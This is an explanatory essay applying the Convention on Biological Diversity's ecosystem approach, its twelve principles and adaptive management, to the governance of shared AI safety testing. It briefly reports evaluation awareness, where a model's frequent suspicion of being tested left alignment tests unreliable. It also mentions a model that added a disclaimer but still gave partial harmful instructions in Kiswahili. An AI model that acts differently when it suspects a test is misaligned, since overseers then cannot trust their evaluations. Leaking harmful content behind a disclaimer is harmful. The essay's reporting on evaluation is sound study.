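# The CBD's Ecosystem Approach as a Model for Governing Shared AI Evaluation

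## What are the ecosystem approach and shared AI evaluation?

The ecosystem approach is a strategy for managing land, water and living things as one connected whole. The member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted it in 2000. The CBD is a 1992 treaty on conserving nature, using it sustainably and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Shared AI evaluation is the testing of AI models for safety with test sets, tools, staff and agreements that serve more than one developer. The two developed separately, one in environmental policy and the other in the technology industry, but they are worth comparing because they face similar difficulties. In both, people with competing aims depend on the same limited resources, nobody understands the ecosystem or AI model well enough to predict its behavior, and no single authority is in charge.

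### The Convention on Biological Diversity

Work on the treaty began in 1988, when the UN Environment Programme convened experts to consider whether the world needed one. Governments adopted the text in Nairobi on 22 May 1992 and opened it for signature two weeks later at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It came into force at the end of 1993. The treaty's administrative office, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2011), publishes the text. Article 1 lists three objectives: to conserve biological diversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources. Biological diversity means variety within a species, between species and among ecosystems. The third objective concerns, for example, what a wild plant's country of origin gets in return when a company makes a medicine from the plant.

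WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists 196 parties to the treaty, including the European Union. The United States signed it in June 1993 but has not ratified it, so it is not a party.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity take decisions together at the Conference of the Parties (COP), which the *Convention Bodies* page on the treaty's official site describes as the governing body. The COP meets about every two years to review progress, adopt programmes of work and give policy guidance. A standing committee of government experts advises it on the science. Each country has one vote, but the EU can vote in place of its member states, with one vote for each that is party to the treaty. Conservation organisations may attend as observers unless a third of the parties present object. The seventeenth meeting, in Yerevan, ended on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions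 on subjects ranging from invasive species to synthetic biology, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

The COP has limited power over any one country. Under the treaty, states keep the sovereign right to exploit their own resources according to their own policies, and many of their duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". The COP agrees on a text rather than managing forests or fisheries itself, and each government then writes a national strategy and reports back on what it has done.

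### The approach, and what counts as an ecosystem

The COP adopted the ecosystem approach at its fifth meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 5 Decision V/6* has an annex that describes the approach, sets out twelve principles, and gives five points of practical guidance. The principles cover who should set management goals, how locally to manage, and what to do about limits, change and money. The parties made the approach the main framework for action under the treaty, to guide national strategies as well as farming, fishing and forestry. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecosystem Approach*, an introductory page on the official site, still describes it as the main framework. Nature reserves and single-species programmes can continue within it. The parties also accepted that there is no single way to carry it out.

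Decision V/6 is soft law, meaning an international text that states have agreed on and that guides them without binding them. The treaty itself binds its parties, but in the decision the COP "recommends the application of the principles" and calls on governments to apply the approach "as appropriate". A government that changes nothing in response therefore doesn't break any rule in the decision.

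Under the treaty, an ecosystem is a changing mix of plants, animals and microbes, together with the non-living things around them, all "interacting as a functional unit". The parties repeated this definition in the decision. The phrase "functional unit" matters most for the approach, because it makes an ecosystem any set of living and non-living things that works together, whatever its size. A habitat is different, since the treaty defines it as the type of place where an organism naturally occurs. The parties concluded that the problem should set the scale at which a manager works, which could be a grain of soil, a pond, a forest or the whole biosphere.

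Suppose fish are dying in a lake because farms upstream use too much fertiliser. A plan that covered only the lake would not address the cause. For this problem, the ecosystem is the lake and every field that drains into it, and the people who need to agree include farmers who may never have seen the lake. If the problem were a fungus in the soil of one field, a much smaller unit would be enough.

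The parties also assumed that managers would work with incomplete knowledge. Ecosystems often respond late, and out of proportion to what people do to them, so surprises are normal. Managers may have to act before scientists have fully established cause and effect. They should use each action to test a belief about the system and change course based on the results, an approach called adaptive management.

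### What an AI safety evaluation is

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirical testing of AI models and systems to assess their safety, capabilities and risks. Some evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Others do red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or assess the risks of using a model in a particular field, such as medicine. Evaluations can take place before or after a company releases a model, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

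Adan and colleagues describe one example, a joint exercise from February 2025 in which an international network of government AI safety institutes tested whether models stay safe when people use them in different languages. The institutes discussed which categories of harm to cover. Singapore's institute then wrote a guide for judging the answers, built a calculator for the scores, and ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform. Kenya's institute judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In some of the failures specific to Kiswahili, a model gave a disclaimer but still supplied part of the harmful instructions. An English-only test would have missed these failures, and a grader who stopped reading at the disclaimer might have missed them too.

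Three kinds of organisation run AI evaluations: developers, outside evaluators and government institutes. Developers test their own models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also hold the data, logs and model access that anyone else would need. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, they largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and how much is made public. Outside evaluators test a model or a company's safety practices but are not part of that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialised private ones and names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Government institutes include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK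 AISI).

Reliance on outside evaluators is growing, but they often have limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most evaluators have also worked without access to developers' live internal systems. That makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

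### What testing depends on

Even the ten-language test needed far more than a list of questions. Adan and colleagues use the term evaluation infrastructure for the material and institutional resources behind a test:

- the computing power to run it
- access to the model, which may extend only to what goes in and what comes out, or also to the model's internal workings
- test sets and benchmarks
- tools that run the tests and score the answers
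- the money, agreements and institutions that keep everything else available from one year to the next.

Skilled people belong on the list too. Writing a good test question for a frontier model takes knowledge of a professional field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that few practitioners in any profession combine all of these, and that the scarcity comes from how expertise develops rather than from a temporary shortage of applicants. The paper calls this group the "evaluative 1%", but that is a label from a companion theoretical paper, not a headcount, and the true share could be larger or smaller. The more modest claim that the combination is rare is easier to accept.

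Demand for these resources continues after a test ends. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should review a finding about a model again when the developer deploys an updated version, and should not assume that a finding from one setting holds in another. If they are right, every release from every developer adds work for the same evaluators.

Evaluation infrastructure is shared when it is used to test more than one developer's models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as "a shared measurement infrastructure" that developers use to judge their own progress, customers to choose products, funders to decide where to put money, and regulators to decide when to step in. A flaw in a widely used test can therefore mislead many people who had no part in writing it.

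Economists distinguish two kinds of shared resource from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Each use of a common-pool resource leaves less for others, as when one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest of the fleet. One person's use of a public good, such as a lighthouse beam, leaves no less for anyone else. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom introduced the term "common-pool resource" in 1977, and *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, discusses research on how institutions govern both kinds. The distinction matters because people tend to overuse common-pool resources and underpay for public goods. AI testing does not fit neatly into either category. Any number of developers can copy a published test set, but a week of an evaluator's time goes to one client, and the evaluator can turn others away.

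### Why compare the two

Only a few organisations offer external tests of frontier models, and competing companies use the same ones. These companies therefore share an interest in the quality of the tests, whether or not they want to pay for it.

Those tests measure models that even their developers understand poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says that how models gain new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Test results do not close this gap. They can be too high, or the test conditions can differ too much from real use, as *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains. Unlike the fish an ecologist counts, models can also recognise that they may be undergoing a test, which researchers call evaluation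 awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Apollo Research's tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model voiced this suspicion so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, that is, whether it would act as its developers intend.

No one has general authority over the testing. The European Union and China regulate AI in different ways, and the United States relies mainly on other tools. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reported that the US would keep to self-regulation after six companies signed commitments on independent audits and internal controls. American states have begun to pass their own laws, and Kalkar and colleagues describe how much these differ. Illinois will require large frontier developers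 to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, whereas California has created an official status for independent evaluators but does not require developers to use one. The UK coordinates the network of government institutes in 2026, but the network has no common rulebook. UK AISI reports growing agreement on core principles, but no settled best practice yet for testing whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

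The CBD's parties faced a comparable combination in 2000 and adopted a set of non-binding principles, with no regulator to enforce them. Could similar principles help competing developers, and the people who test their models, look after the means of testing they all depend on?

The comparison is an analogy to examine, not an established policy proposal. Some writers have applied ideas from environmental governance to AI, but the parties to the CBD wrote Decision V/6 for governments managing land, water and living resources, and nothing in it concerns software. Dave and colleagues use "ecosystem" in AI evaluation to mean a network of companies, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and media that react to one another. The shared word is not evidence that advice about lakes and forests will work for test sets. That depends on whether AI testing has the features that made the advice sensible,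 starting with a resource that careless use can damage and users who have some reason to look after it.

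## What do the twelve principles say about nature, people and money?

A model for shared AI testing based on the ecosystem approach would mainly borrow its twelve principles, so their wording matters. Decision V/6 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) states each principle briefly, then gives a paragraph of reasons. The principles began at a workshop that the governments of the Netherlands and Malawi convened, and people who work with the CBD sometimes call them the Malawi Principles. At COP 5 the parties kept the workshop's order and most of its wording but greatly expanded the principle on economics.

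| No. | The principle in plain words | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Society chooses the aims of managing land, water and living resources. | People |
| 2 | Manage at the lowest appropriate level. | People |
| 3 | Consider the effects on neighbouring and other ecosystems. | Resource |
| 4 | Manage the ecosystem in its economic context: reduce market distortions, align incentives, and make costs and benefits count within the ecosystem as far as feasible. | Money |
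| 5 | Give priority to conserving the ecosystem's structure and functioning, so that it keeps providing its services. | Resource |
| 6 | Stay within the limits of the ecosystem's functioning. | Resource |
| 7 | Work at the appropriate scales of space and time. | Resource |
| 8 | Set objectives for the long term. | Resource |
| 9 | Accept that change is inevitable. | Resource |
| 10 | Balance the conservation and use of biological diversity, and combine the two. | Resource |
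| 11 | Consider all relevant information, including scientific, indigenous and local knowledge. | People |
| 12 | Involve all relevant sectors of society and scientific disciplines. | People |

The parties called the principles complementary and interlinked, and did not rank them. Only the principles on limits (6) and change (9) contain the word "must", but they are no more binding than the others.

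The list of principles mixes subjects. Shepherd (2004), in *The Ecosystem Approach*, a field guide for the conservation union IUCN, rearranged the principles into five steps for people planning a project. Planners first work out who has a stake and where the ecosystem's boundary lies. They then study how the ecosystem works and who should manage it, before turning to economics, effects on neighbouring ecosystems and long-term goals. That order suits fieldwork, but the reasoning behind the principles is easier to follow by subject.

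### The resource

Principle 5 covers the structure and functioning of ecosystems. The parties argued that the interactions among species, and between species and their surroundings, matter more for long-term biological diversity than "simply protection of species". For example, a government could ban duck hunting on a lake and still lose the ducks if the reeds they nest in died. The same interactions produce ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as pollinated crops.

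Principle 6 concerns the limits to what people can take from an ecosystem and how much disturbance it can tolerate. According to notes the parties added in 2004, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's Decision VII/11, an ecosystem pushed beyond these limits changes substantially, usually losing species and becoming less productive and less able to process waste. The limits differ between places and shift over time, and small pressures can add up. The parties advised precaution because they accepted that nobody could yet define the limits precisely and that science might never fully do so. They also warned that temporary conditions can affect the limits. For example, after several wet years a pasture may seem able to feed more cattle than it can in a normal year.

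Under Principle 3, managers should consider how their actions affect other ecosystems, including distant ones, which migrating animals can connect. Shepherd gives the example of a ban on certain farming practices in one ecosystem, which might concentrate those practices in the next. Good management can spread too. In 1994 the chairman of Bermi, a Tanzanian village, closed its part of a badly eroded slope to grazing animals. Two neighbouring villages then closed theirs, and more followed once they saw plants growing back.

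Under Principle 7, the scale of management has to fit the objectives, and the parties expected users, managers, scientists and indigenous and local peoples to define the boundaries together. Agreeing on boundaries can be hard even when everyone is willing to try. Shepherd describes the border between Niger and Nigeria, where farmers stay in one place and herders move several hundred kilometres north and south each year with the rains. Rivers there often do not divide the land into obvious units, so each group has its own idea of the ecosystem, and the areas overlap. Time can also be a problem, because a government's planning period may be much shorter than the process it is trying to manage, or officials may react too slowly to a sudden change.

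Principles 8 and 9 also concern time. Managers should set long-term objectives because the effects of an action may take years to appear, while people tend to prefer quick gains. Managers must also expect the ecosystem to change whatever they do, so a long-term plan to keep a forest exactly as it is today would fail. The parties reconciled the two principles in 2004 by aiming to maintain natural processes rather than any fixed state. Some of those processes are destructive in the short run, and managers may need to restore a traditional pattern of disturbance. The parties also advised caution about decisions that close off later options, and they made adaptive management the method for responding to surprises.

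Principle 10 is about balancing conservation with use. The workshop's version, copied in *Malawi Principles for the Ecosystem Approach* on the website of NINA, a Norwegian research institute, used only the word "balance". The parties added "integration" because they objected to dividing nature into areas with full protection and areas with none. They preferred a range of measures, from strict protection to human-made landscapes. Shepherd gives an example from the highlands of Indonesian Papua, where the forest department had classified thousands of square kilometres as a single national park, although the clans who lived there divided the forest into seven kinds of zone, each with its own uses and protections. The clans' system was much closer to the range of measures the parties wanted.

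### The people

An ecologist can predict what will happen to a valley if engineers flood it for a reservoir, but under Principle 1 society decides whether to prefer the reservoir to the valley. The parties noted that different groups see the same ecosystem in terms of their own economic, cultural and social needs. They called indigenous peoples and local communities living on the land important stakeholders whose rights managers should recognise. They also wanted management to respect nature's intrinsic value, meaning its worth apart from any use, as well as its benefits to people.

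A "societal choice" could mean anything from a national vote to a meeting of fishermen. In 2004 the parties described it as a negotiation with trade-offs among people who want different things. They said everyone should know who makes the decision, by what process and on what criteria. Someone should also speak for those who cannot represent themselves, and the needs of future generations and the natural world should be adequately represented.

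In Principle 2, the parties called for management to be decentralised "to the lowest appropriate level". This is often shortened to "decentralise", which omits the condition that the level be appropriate. The parties expected people close to an ecosystem to know it better and take more responsibility for it, but in 2004 they qualified this with "often, but not always". Their guidelines for choosing a level include whether a body represents the right community, has the capacity to manage, and has other duties that create a conflict of interest. Efficiency also matters, because a local body may have too little work to keep experts in practice, and moving the task to a higher level can solve that.

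Tanzania's system, as Shepherd describes it, is one example of an appropriate level. Since 1974 villages have owned and controlled their farmland and nearby common land, and since 1996 they have also managed village forest reserves. A village assembly with representatives from every household decides on land use, and a committee appoints patrols to check that people follow the plan. Villages must obey district bylaws, such as those on conserving sloping land, and the district deals with land problems between villages.

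Principle 11 concerns information, and Principle 12 concerns who takes part. Under Principle 11, managers should use scientific, indigenous and local knowledge, share relevant information with everyone involved, and state the assumptions behind a proposed decision so that others can check them. Local knowledge can correct official figures. In Thailand, villagers' research on a tributary of the Mekong showed that regional fisheries statistics understated how much the river's plants and animals were worth to poor people.

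Principle 12 calls for involving the relevant sectors of society and scientific disciplines, because a problem in a wetland may start on a farm or with a new road. It includes no method for deciding whose views should count most. Shepherd proposes ranking first the people who depend most on the resource and are most likely to manage it, with national officials and international conservation organisations usually third. This ranking protects local people from more powerful groups, but the parties did not adopt it. It also fits poorly where people who live elsewhere bear much of the burden.

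### The money

The economic principle was a single sentence at the Malawi workshop, about the need to understand the ecosystem in an economic context. At COP 5 the parties added that people usually need to manage it in that context too, and attached three clauses. They reasoned that the greatest threat to biological diversity comes from other uses of land, which often replace it because markets undervalue nature and subsidies favour conversion.

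People who have to apply the clauses find them difficult. For *Exploring experiences of the Ecosystem Approach*, Waylen, Blackstock and Holstead (2013) interviewed people from 24 UK projects. One project manager found the vocabulary "fairly unhelpful" and asked what it meant to "internalize costs and benefits in the given ecosystem to the extent feasible".

An example with invented numbers illustrates the three clauses. Suppose a farmer owns two marshes above a town. Each marsh holds back floodwater and saves the town $7,000 a year in damage. The farmer earns nothing from either marsh but could drain them to grow grain. After drainage and farming costs, grain sales would leave the farmer with a loss of $2,000 a year on the wetter marsh and a profit of $3,000 a year on the drier one. The government also pays a subsidy of $6,000 a year for each new field of grain.

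With the subsidy, the farmer gains $4,000 a year by draining the wetter marsh and $9,000 by draining the drier one, so the farmer drains both. The table shows yearly gains and losses compared with leaving both marshes alone and paying nobody.

| Arrangement | Marshes drained | Farmer | Taxpayers | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain subsidy | Both | +$13,000 | −$12,000 | −$14,000 | −$13,000 |
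| No subsidy | Drier one | +$3,000 | $0 | −$7,000 | −$4,000 |
| No subsidy, and the town pays the farmer $4,000 to keep the drier marsh | Neither | +$4,000 | $0 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| No subsidy, and the farmer must pay for any flood damage from draining | Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first clause is to reduce market distortions that harm biological diversity, which here means ending the subsidy. Draining the wetter marsh would then lose money, so the farmer would leave it alone and taxpayers would save $12,000. The farmer would still drain the drier marsh, because doing so gains the farmer $3,000 and the town bears the whole $7,000 loss.

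The second clause is to align incentives with conservation and sustainable use. The farmer needs an incentive worth more than $3,000 a year to keep the drier marsh, so a payment of $4,000 would be enough. A payment for the wetter marsh would be wasted, since the farmer would keep that one anyway.

In the third clause, internalising a cost or benefit means making it count for the person whose decision causes it. If the national government paid the $4,000, the farmer would have the right incentive, but distant taxpayers would be paying for the town's flood protection. If the town pays, the people who benefit bear the cost, and they are still $3,000 a year better off than if the drier marsh were drained. The law could instead make the farmer liable for flood damage. Draining the drier marsh would then cost the farmer $7,000 for a gain of $3,000.

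The last two arrangements save the same marshes but leave the farmer and the town with different amounts of money. The parties' reasons support both, since they wanted those who control a resource to benefit from it and those who cause environmental costs to pay. Principle 4 does not settle whether a farmer who drains a marsh is harming the town or just ceasing to do it a favour, which depends on what rights each side had to begin with.

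Canada had a similar problem. Van Kooten (1993), in *Bioeconomic Evaluation of Government Agricultural Programs on Wetlands Conversion*, modelled farmland in the pothole region, where wetlands provide habitat for ducks and other waterfowl. Under the grain programmes of the time, about 19 percent of the land stayed unimproved and suitable for waterfowl. In the model, removing government subsidies raised that share to 43 percent. Habitat programmes also paid too little to compete, offering farmers at most $30 an acre when van Kooten valued marginal land at $50 to $60. These are one model's estimates for policies more than thirty years old, but they suggest that a government can pay farmers to conserve wetlands while giving them a stronger financial incentive to drain them.

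For a real marsh, the town's $7,000 would be the hardest number to estimate. In *From rhetoric to measurement*, Lloyd‐Smith, Boxall and Belcher (2026) reviewed the economics of Canadian wetlands and found sparse evidence on their benefits. Estimates of conservation costs varied widely between wetlands, which is a reason to choose carefully where to pay. The parties had also noted in 2004 that most environmental goods are public goods, which are hard to include in markets even after they have been valued.

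The economic principle works only if managers also choose a suitable scale, because it applies "in the given ecosystem". If they drew the boundary around the farm alone, the flood damage would fall outside it and would not count. Shepherd warns against keeping the benefits inside one ecosystem while exporting the costs to the next. On the Mekong, upstream dams and irrigation schemes can harm plants and animals that poor people downstream rely on, so Shepherd argues that downstream needs must help shape upstream use.

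Governments are still working on the first clause. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reported that in October 2026 the parties made action on subsidies and incentives that harm nature a priority through 2030.

### Five points of guidance

The parties followed the principles with five points on how to apply them, which also have their own page, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Operational guidance for application of the ecosystem approach*:

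1. Focus on the relationships and processes within the ecosystem.
2. Enhance benefit-sharing.
3. Use adaptive management.
4. Act at the scale that suits the issue, and decentralise to the lowest level as appropriate.
5. Ensure that different sectors, such as farming and fisheries, cooperate.

Most of this guidance repeats the principles in more practical terms. For cooperation between sectors, for example, the parties suggested bodies that bring several ministries together, or networks for sharing information. The points on benefit-sharing and scale add more to the principles.

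The treaty's benefit-sharing objective concerns only genetic resources, but the guidance covers all the benefits that a working ecosystem provides. These should reach "the stakeholders responsible for their production and management". In *Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, a legal study of the treaty, Morgera and Tsioumani (2011) describe how interpretations of its references to benefit-sharing have evolved significantly.

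The parties had a practical reason for sharing benefits, as well as fairness. In 2004 they noted that people who control land but gain nothing from keeping it natural are likely to turn to unsustainable uses that pay in the short term. The farmer above the town is in this position. Besides money, the guidance includes helping local communities build the skills and means to manage ecosystems, valuing nature properly, and replacing harmful incentives with local rewards for good management.

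The point on scale includes a rule that decisions about common property should be made at a scale "large enough to encompass the effects of practices by all the relevant stakeholders". If five villages fish one lake and only one limits its catch, boats from the other four can take the fish it leaves behind, so a decision has to cover all five. The parties added that such decisions need suitable institutions, including ways to resolve conflicts where necessary, and that some problems need cooperation between countries or even worldwide.

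"Common property" strictly describes who owns a resource, so it differs from "common-pool resource", though a lake that the villages own jointly can be both. The rule makes most sense for common-pool resources, because one user's restraint achieves little there unless the others also hold back.

### What the parties added in 2004

By the seventh COP, some countries had used the approach for several years. In Decision VII/11, the parties kept the twelve principles unchanged and added notes on the reasons for each, along with practical guidelines.

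The guidelines on Principle 1 deal most directly with power. An open meeting can still be unfair, since a company can send lawyers while a poor farmer may lose a day's income by attending. The parties therefore asked for a process that "compensates for any inequities of power in society", so that women, the poor, indigenous people and others whom decision-makers often ignore can take part fully. They mentioned equal access to information and the ability to participate, but did not prescribe a method. Shepherd suggests holding a regular forum and helping local people prepare what they want to present. The parties also warned that too much consultation can cause "stakeholder fatigue", and told managers to reuse views they already knew instead of repeatedly asking the same people.

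Other guidelines cover how to divide the work. A central government might take strategic decisions, a local agency might handle daily operations, and a community might decide how to share benefits among its members. Before moving a task to another level, governments should make sure the body receiving it has the money, systems and authority to do it.

The parties also decided not to revise the principles until the approach "has been more fully tested". They acknowledged that the wording was not always precise, but concluded that countries needed more explanation rather than different principles. Waiting was consistent with their own advice to learn from experience, but it also meant asking governments to apply a text that the parties knew was imprecise in places.

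One fault was the lack of measurable goals. An annex compares the approach with sustainable forest management, which has criteria and indicators for checking results as well as principles. By then, 149 countries with 95 percent of the world's forests were applying such criteria and indicators. The annex concludes that work on the ecosystem approach had focused on describing the principles and needed clear objectives and more attention to outcomes.

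The adopted text is also poorly drafted. Under Principle 2, a list of good governance arrangements ends with an editor's comment that was never removed: "Note that this is not a complete enough list". Under Principle 11, two bullet points are blank. Morgera and Tsioumani criticise the "convoluted, repetitious, and disorderly drafting" of COP decisions in general, which they see as an obstacle for the national officials who have to carry them out.

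### Where the principles pull against each other

The clearest conflict is between managing locally and dealing with effects that cross boundaries. If the farmer with the two marshes lives in a village that profits from grain, the village may well vote to drain both and leave the town to deal with the floods. The word "appropriate" allows a higher authority to step in, and the common-property rule favours a decision that includes the town. Dividing the work between levels also helps, but somebody has to decide which questions are strategic and which are local. The parties recognised that splitting responsibilities can also do harm, and asked the bodies involved to link their decisions and share information.

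Managing at a scale that suits the ecosystem can make it harder to involve people. Waylen and colleagues found that the largest projects in their study, which dealt with whole areas of sea, had very little input from anyone except public agencies and local authorities. One fairly large coastal project, at Thanet, did involve people well, so large projects can still be participatory, though it takes more work.

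Society's freedom to choose its aims can conflict with the instruction to stay within the ecosystem's limits. Waylen and colleagues ask what should happen when partners in a project have priorities that may damage the ecosystem further. If everyone knew the limits, people could choose among the options within them. But nobody knows exactly where the limits are, so an argument about aims easily becomes an argument about limits, and people who would lose income from a cautious estimate have a reason to dispute it. Another difficulty is deciding which society chooses. Some of the UK projects with strong local influence struggled to reconcile local aims with national policy.

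The parties wanted managers to respect nature's intrinsic value, but in 2004 they also included "intrinsic values" among the things managers should assess using economic valuation. A price can measure what people would pay to keep a marsh, but it is much less clear how it could measure what the marsh is worth apart from people. *Environmental valuation and knowledge production in Swedish marine and water management* discusses a related concern, that research on managing the sea may treat nature as a resource for human use.

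Long-term aims can also conflict with urgent needs. A family that needs firewood this winter cannot wait twenty years for a forest to recover. Under the guidelines on Principle 8, managers should take hunger, poverty and shelter into account when they plan for future generations, but local decision-makers choose how much weight to give those needs.

The parties treated the other conflicts in the same way. In Decision VII/11 they asked governments to consider all twelve principles and give each "appropriate weight" according to local conditions. This flexibility is sensible because the same list has to apply to both deserts and coral reefs. But it means that one government could drain a marsh because local people chose to, another could save a similar marsh to protect the town downstream, and both could claim to follow the ecosystem approach. Waylen and colleagues recommend considering every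 principle at the planning stage, even if a project then has good reasons not to emphasise some of them. Anyone judging the project later can ask whether its managers neglected a principle on purpose or never thought about it.

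## How does adaptive management work, and when does it pay?

Adaptive management was already more than twenty years old when the CBD's parties chose it, under Principle 9, as the way to respond to change. Ecologists had developed it for fisheries and forests, where officials had to set catch limits and spraying programmes long before anyone understood the fish or the insects. Besides being willing to change course, managers have to write down what they are unsure about and then act in a way that will help them find out. This costs money and sometimes leads to a loss of fish.

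### Origins in fisheries and forests

The ecologists C.S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s, partly at IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. *Adaptive management* (Rist) says they were responding to how much uncertainty managers faced, and to frustration with attempts to combine knowledge and make predictions through modelling. Holling presented the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which the UN Environment Programme helped to fund. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) traces the name to an earthquake in Managua, where survivors got more help from their extended families than from the city's formal services. Holling saw a similarity to how ecosystems recover.

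At first the method was largely a way of organising people. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of the book for officials, describes a series of workshops over about a year. Scientists, officials and advocates of conflicting interests built a computer model of the problem together, and between meetings specialists filled in the gaps. Monitoring continued after officials chose a policy. Holling's group wanted this process to replace the usual impact statement, a long catalogue of possible effects that officials compiled once. Such one-off plans often went wrong later. In Canada, for example, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect, had saved forests and jobs, but after years of it the forest was more vulnerable to outbreaks and the remaining options were few and costly.

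Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, treated management itself as the experiment. The usual advice for a poorly understood fishery was to harvest cautiously while scientists did more research. Walters objected that caution keeps a fish population within the range already observed, so nobody learns how it would behave outside that range. Small studies can't reveal important effects that appear only at full scale, such as disease spreading through a large run of salmon.

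### The cycle, step by step

Walters's main example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Managers begin by stating an objective, ideally one they have agreed with the people it affects. The obvious objective for salmon is the largest average catch over many years, but fishing crews may care more about avoiding a disastrous season. The choice affects policy because letting a fixed number of fish escape to spawn each year tends to give the highest average catch, while taking a constant share of the fish better balances a high catch with a steady one.

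Next, managers write down rival hypotheses, each precise enough to yield a prediction. In records from 1939 to 1973, the number of fish available to catch rose roughly in proportion to the number of adults that had spawned in the Fraser four years earlier. Walters drew two curves that fitted these records. If many more fish spawned, the runs would keep growing for some time under the first curve, but under the second they would soon peak and then decline, perhaps because of disease on crowded spawning grounds.

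The managers then need an action whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is right. The two curves agreed at the usual number of spawners, so Walters and a colleague, Ray Hilborn, proposed letting many more fish spawn. Crews would have caught less in the meantime, and some biologists feared the crews would lose confidence in the managers. Walters (1997) recalls in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* that government biologists suggested a cheaper trial at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn thought such a trial would be misleading, because salmon might return to abandoned spawning grounds only when the whole run was large.

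Once the action is under way, managers monitor the results and compare them with each hypothesis's predictions. Walters does this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a manager starts with even odds on the two curves and lets many fish spawn. Four years later a large run returns. If a large run had a 60 percent chance under the rising curve and a 15 percent chance under the declining curve, it was four times as likely under the rising curve. The odds therefore move from even to four to one in favor of the rising curve, and its probability rises from 50 to 80 percent. If a large run had a 60 percent chance under both curves, the odds would have stayed even, and counting the fish more carefully would not have changed them.

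Finally, managers revise the policy and begin again. Walters describes a major sockeye stock in British Columbia whose runs had been shrinking for more than a decade. An analysis around 1980 indicated that several times as many fish should spawn. After heated debate, managers agreed to rebuild the runs, partly as an "experiment in rehabilitation".

### Trial and error, passive and active management

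A manager using trial and error adopts a policy that seems sensible, keeps it until something goes wrong, and then tries another. This can work, but without a prediction to check, it is hard to know whether a bad year came from the policy or the weather. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, compares trial and error with adaptive management and laboratory experiments. Trial and error gives practical knowledge about a particular problem. Adaptive management supports stronger conclusions about causes, but they may come too late to be useful.

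In passive adaptive management, managers choose the policy that looks best given current knowledge, monitor the results and update their model. In active adaptive management, they also choose actions partly for what they expect to learn, so managers of a fishery may accept a smaller catch now to make better decisions later. Some writers instead call management passive if it improves one model and active if it compares several. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, prefer to define active management by its additional aim of reducing uncertainty. They don't consider active management always better, since passive management is easier to start, sometimes cheaper, and sufficient when more information would hardly improve results.

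Passive management can fail badly, though. Walters cites analyses of managers who fit a simple model to each year's catch and adjust their policy accordingly. This works well if the stock was unexploited at the start. If people had already overfished it, the managers often never find out, and they keep it at an unproductively low level. The only reliable remedy in one analysis was to ignore the policy at first and stop fishing for 10 to 20 years. Walters also watched staff enter new data, get an estimate far from the old one, search for an arithmetic error, find none, and continue using the old figures.

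### Four ponds

An invented example shows what a trial can be worth. A manager has four similar ponds and plans for ten years. All four can sustain the same yearly catch, which is equally likely to be 10 or 30 fish per pond. If it is 10, a pond fished at 30 a year will yield that catch for two years and then collapse for good.

Taking 10 fish a year from each pond is safe and yields 400. The manager learns nothing from it, because each pond will supply 10 whichever figure is true.

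Alternatively, the manager could spend two years taking 30 fish a year from one pond and 10 a year from each of the other three, for a total of 120. If the trial pond stays healthy, the manager takes 30 a year from each pond for the remaining eight years, which adds 960 fish and brings the total to 1,080. If the trial pond collapses, it has supplied 60 fish, and the other three supply 300 over the ten years, for a total of 360. The average of the two outcomes is 720.

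A collapse may do further damage, for example to birds that feed at the pond. If that damage is equivalent to losing X fish, and a collapse happens half the time, the trial is worth 720 minus half of X, which is more than 400 only if X is below 640.

| Plan | Total if ponds sustain 30 | Total if ponds sustain 10 | Average | Better than the safe plan if damage per collapsed pond is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
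| Take 10 from every pond (safe plan) | 400 | 400 | 400 | – |
| Take 30 from one pond for two years, then adjust all four | 1,080 | 360 | 720 | 640 |
| Take 30 from all four from the start | 1,200 | 240 | 720 | 160 |
| Take 30 from one pond, but keep the other three at 10 whatever happens | 600 | 360 | 480 | 160 |

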